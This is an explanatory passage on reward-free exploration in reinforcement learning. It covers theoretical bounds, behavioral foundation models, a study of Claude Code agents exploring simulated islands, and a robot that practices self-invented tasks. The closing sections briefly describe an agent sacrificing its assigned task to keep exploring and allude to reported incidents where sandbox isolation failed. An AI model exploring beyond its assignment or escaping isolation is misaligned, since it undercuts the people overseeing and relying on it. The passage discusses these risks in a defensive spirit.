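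The logarithm arises because more tasks give the agent more chances to misjudge one badly from unlucky data, but the probability of a large error falls exponentially as data accumulate. A little more data therefore protects against many more tasks. Zhang and colleagues prove that some growth with log N is unavoidable when the agent has to estimate the rewards from samples. If it receives the exact reward functions instead, it can treat nearly identical ones as a single task. The number of distinct reward functions is then finite but exponentially large, and its logarithm is proportional to HSA, so a factor that is modest for a list of tasks becomes large for all possible tasks.

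In *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) reduced the leading term of the sample complexity to H³SA/ε² for a moderately long list of reward functions fixed before exploration. This matches the best possible rate for a single known reward, so for such a list the agent needs almost no extra samples when it explores without knowing its task.

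That conclusion needs care, because the bound also has a lower-order term that becomes negligible only when ε is very small. With 100 states, four actions and ten steps, ε would have to be below about 1 in 64 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms. Ridel and Cohen raised this threshold to about 1 in 1,000. The comparison also leaves out rewards the agent could have earned while exploring, which matter if it is already in use.

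### Pretraining without rewards

Researchers have tested the same idea with neural networks. In 2021, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (URLB) had agents control simulated robots with only a curiosity reward, then gave them a short time to learn each of 12 tasks. None of the methods solved the benchmark. ExORL, from 2022, separated exploring from learning more completely. Curious agents collected data, researchers labeled the data with the rewards for a task, and a second agent learned from the labeled data without exploring. Ordinary learning algorithms did well when the first agent's exploration had produced varied enough data.

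It is hard to say which curiosity reward collects the best data. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues) compared six such rewards in simulated environments. Information gain was usually best for discovering states and learning an accurate model, while novelty was best for visiting all states evenly, which helps if rewards may later appear somewhere new. A combination of the two came close to the best on all three measures and also did well at collecting task rewards. The ranking of the individual rewards depended heavily on the environment.

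Many current systems are *behavioral foundation models*. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes them as models that train on data without rewards and can then supply a near-optimal policy for a wide class of reward functions, with no further training. They typically do this in three steps:

1. The model learns to describe each state with a short list of numbers, called features.
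2. It learns a family of policies and predicts how much of each feature a policy will encounter in the future, with discounting. These predictions are *successor features*.
3. Given a reward function, it finds the weights that best reproduce the reward from the features, and runs the policy for those weights.

Suppose a cleaning robot has one feature for being in the kitchen and another for being on the stairs. If a policy's successor features are 3 for the kitchen and 1 for the stairs, and the reward is 2 in the kitchen and −1 on the stairs, the policy's expected return is 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. The robot can use this calculation to compare policies for a new reward without trying them.

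A short list of features can't distinguish every possible reward. In *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, Ollivier (2025) looks for the features that give the highest expected return under a prior over tasks. The priors he considers include unrelated random rewards at every state, rewards that change smoothly between neighboring states, and a few randomly placed goals. When the features can't distinguish several rewards, the best policy is the optimal one for their average.

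A policy optimized for this average reward can fail to explore when exploring would help. Suppose a prize is in the left room with probability 0.6 and otherwise in the right room, and the code doesn't distinguish the two cases. The policy for the average reward favors the left room. An agent that could observe and remember its rewards would look there first, then try the right room if it found nothing. Ollivier notes that the standard setting assumes the reward is fully specified before the agent acts.

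Bagot (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, points out that this assumption fails when the agent sees the reward only after acting, as with a user's feedback. He proposes exploring with the model's own policies and treats the choice among them much like a bandit problem. An agent with broad pretraining therefore has less to learn later, but it may still have to find out what its task is.

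Other problems remain even when the reward is known. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) finds that the usual way of fitting the weights optimizes accuracy across all states, so it can misjudge the few where the reward is high. According to *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), these models adapt to new rewards in a fixed environment but fail when the environment is different.

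### Thirteen agents on an island

Language-model agents can explore without a curiosity reward in their training algorithm. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues put 13 copies of an agent called Eko on separate simulated islands for 30 hours each. Eko was the coding assistant Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, with a simulated body and a folder for notes. Each island had hills, 12 cubes, a rock and a ring. Nobody gave the agents a task, and a program prompted them to continue whenever they stopped.

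Every hour, the island returned to its original state and each agent lost everything except its files. The agents climbed hills, built towers, arranged the cubes into pictures and tested the island's physics. Almost all of them discovered that throwing the rock hard enough produced extra cubes. Six found that throwing a block mid-jump sent it much higher, which the island's designers hadn't known was possible.

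Cloos and colleagues then gave each agent four tasks, with an hour for each, and compared the results with those of 13 newcomers that had the same model but no notes.

| Task | After 30 hours | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that built more than two five-block towers | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Average number of objects placed on the highest point | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Agents that failed to throw a block onto the highest point | 3 of 13 | more than half |
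| Height of the tallest tower | similar | similar |

If experience made no difference, a gap as large as the one in the first row would appear by chance about 4% of the time. Erasing parts of the agents' notes gives stronger evidence about the cause. When the researchers erased every mention of the rock trick from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other tasks stayed about the same. Erasing the jumping throw from another agent's notes made it take 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the highest point, but also led it to place more objects there, apparently because it went back to carrying them.

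Some of the agents' notes hurt their performance. One agent had written that placing blocks by hand was unreliable and that it should throw them into position instead. It built taller towers after the researchers removed this belief. Another agent never recorded how to jump onto platforms, and never got onto one in 30 hours or in the later tests. The agents rarely deleted anything they had written, so a mistake from the first day could affect every later task.

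The study shows that unguided experience can be useful, but not that it is the best preparation. The newcomers had no experience, and no group spent 30 hours on assigned practice or reading a manual. The designers had also built the rock trick into the island for agents to find. The agents had some direction too, because their instructions described them as curious and easily bored. The researchers ran five more agents without that description to see how much it affected their behavior, but the comparison with newcomers used the original 13.

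### A robot that practices first

*Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) makes a more controlled comparison of ways to explore. Its system, RATs, is a team of language-model agents that writes programs to control a robot arm. Before it receives any tasks, it spends 50 rounds inventing its own. It writes a program for each one, checks every step, tries again after failures and saves working code in a library of skills.

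The system picks its practice tasks by multiplying two scores. The first is an average of 1/√(n + 1), where n is the number of times it has tried a skill on an object. The second is 4r(1 − r), where r is the estimated success rate of the skills the task requires. An untried combination with an estimated success rate of 0.9 scores 1 × 0.36 = 0.36. One tried three times, with an estimated success rate of 0.5, scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the system practices the second combination. This rule favors unfamiliar tasks of medium difficulty, but doesn't estimate how useful a skill will be later.

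The researchers tested the saved skills on 60 new tasks in LIBERO-PRO, the simulator where the robot had practiced. Either a simple agent or the full team, with its extra planning and checking, could use the skills.

| Practice before the tests | Simple agent | Full team |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 36.3% |
| 50 randomly chosen tasks | 24.7% | 38.3% |
| 50 tasks chosen for novelty and difficulty | 32.3% | 44.3% |

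Random practice barely helped, so the choice of what to explore mattered more than the amount. The full team without any practice did better than the simple agent with the best practice, so much of the system's improvement came from how it carried out tasks. Curious practice raised the simple agent's success rate from 27% to 51% on tests with objects in new positions, but the rate stayed at 23% on one set of spatial tasks.

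Skills from LIBERO-PRO also raised the success rate in a different simulator, from 40.3% to 49.1%. Lifting an object with two arms improved from 10% to 34%, although the robot had practiced with only one arm. Handing an object from one arm to the other got slightly worse, and assembling a nut never worked. On a real robot, the skills raised successes from 24 to 31 out of 80 attempts, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a saved skill can make performance worse when it doesn't fit the new task.

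### Ending the exploratory phase

People chose when each of these designs stops exploring. Jin and colleagues' agent has a fixed number of episodes, and the robot stops inventing tasks and updating its library before the tests begin. The Eko agents had no stopping point of their own. One spent the second half of its 30 hours laying out a different pattern of cubes every hour, long after it had made its most useful discoveries.

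An agent that keeps preparing for unknown tasks after it starts work continues to have a reason to explore. Suppose the agent is playing a game in which action 1 is rewarded 90% of the time, so learning about action 2 would not help it in that game. If it also expects 1,000 later rounds with an unknown λ, a single demonstration of action 2 is worth 3.5 to it, and it would give up that much reward from its current task to see one. To prevent this, designers can leave possible future tasks out of the agent's objective once it has an assignment, and schedule a separate period for exploration when they want it.

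A time limit doesn't make exploration safe, because an agent can do serious damage in its first hour. Cloos and colleagues argue that self-directed agents need extra monitoring and places built for safe exploration, and that they shouldn't improvise while driving a car or working in a factory. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) is a theoretical paper with a more encouraging result, given in its title. But an agent can't discover from scratch which actions are fatal without risking some of them, so it has to start with some safe behavior.

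The isolation also has to be real, which it wasn't in the incidents that Anthropic reported. Simulated exploration is a reasonable way to prepare for unknown tasks if the simulator is closed off and resembles the place where the agent will work. If the agent stores what it learns as notes or code, as both Eko and the robot did, people can also read those files and remove a false belief or a dangerous skill before the agent gets its first real task.
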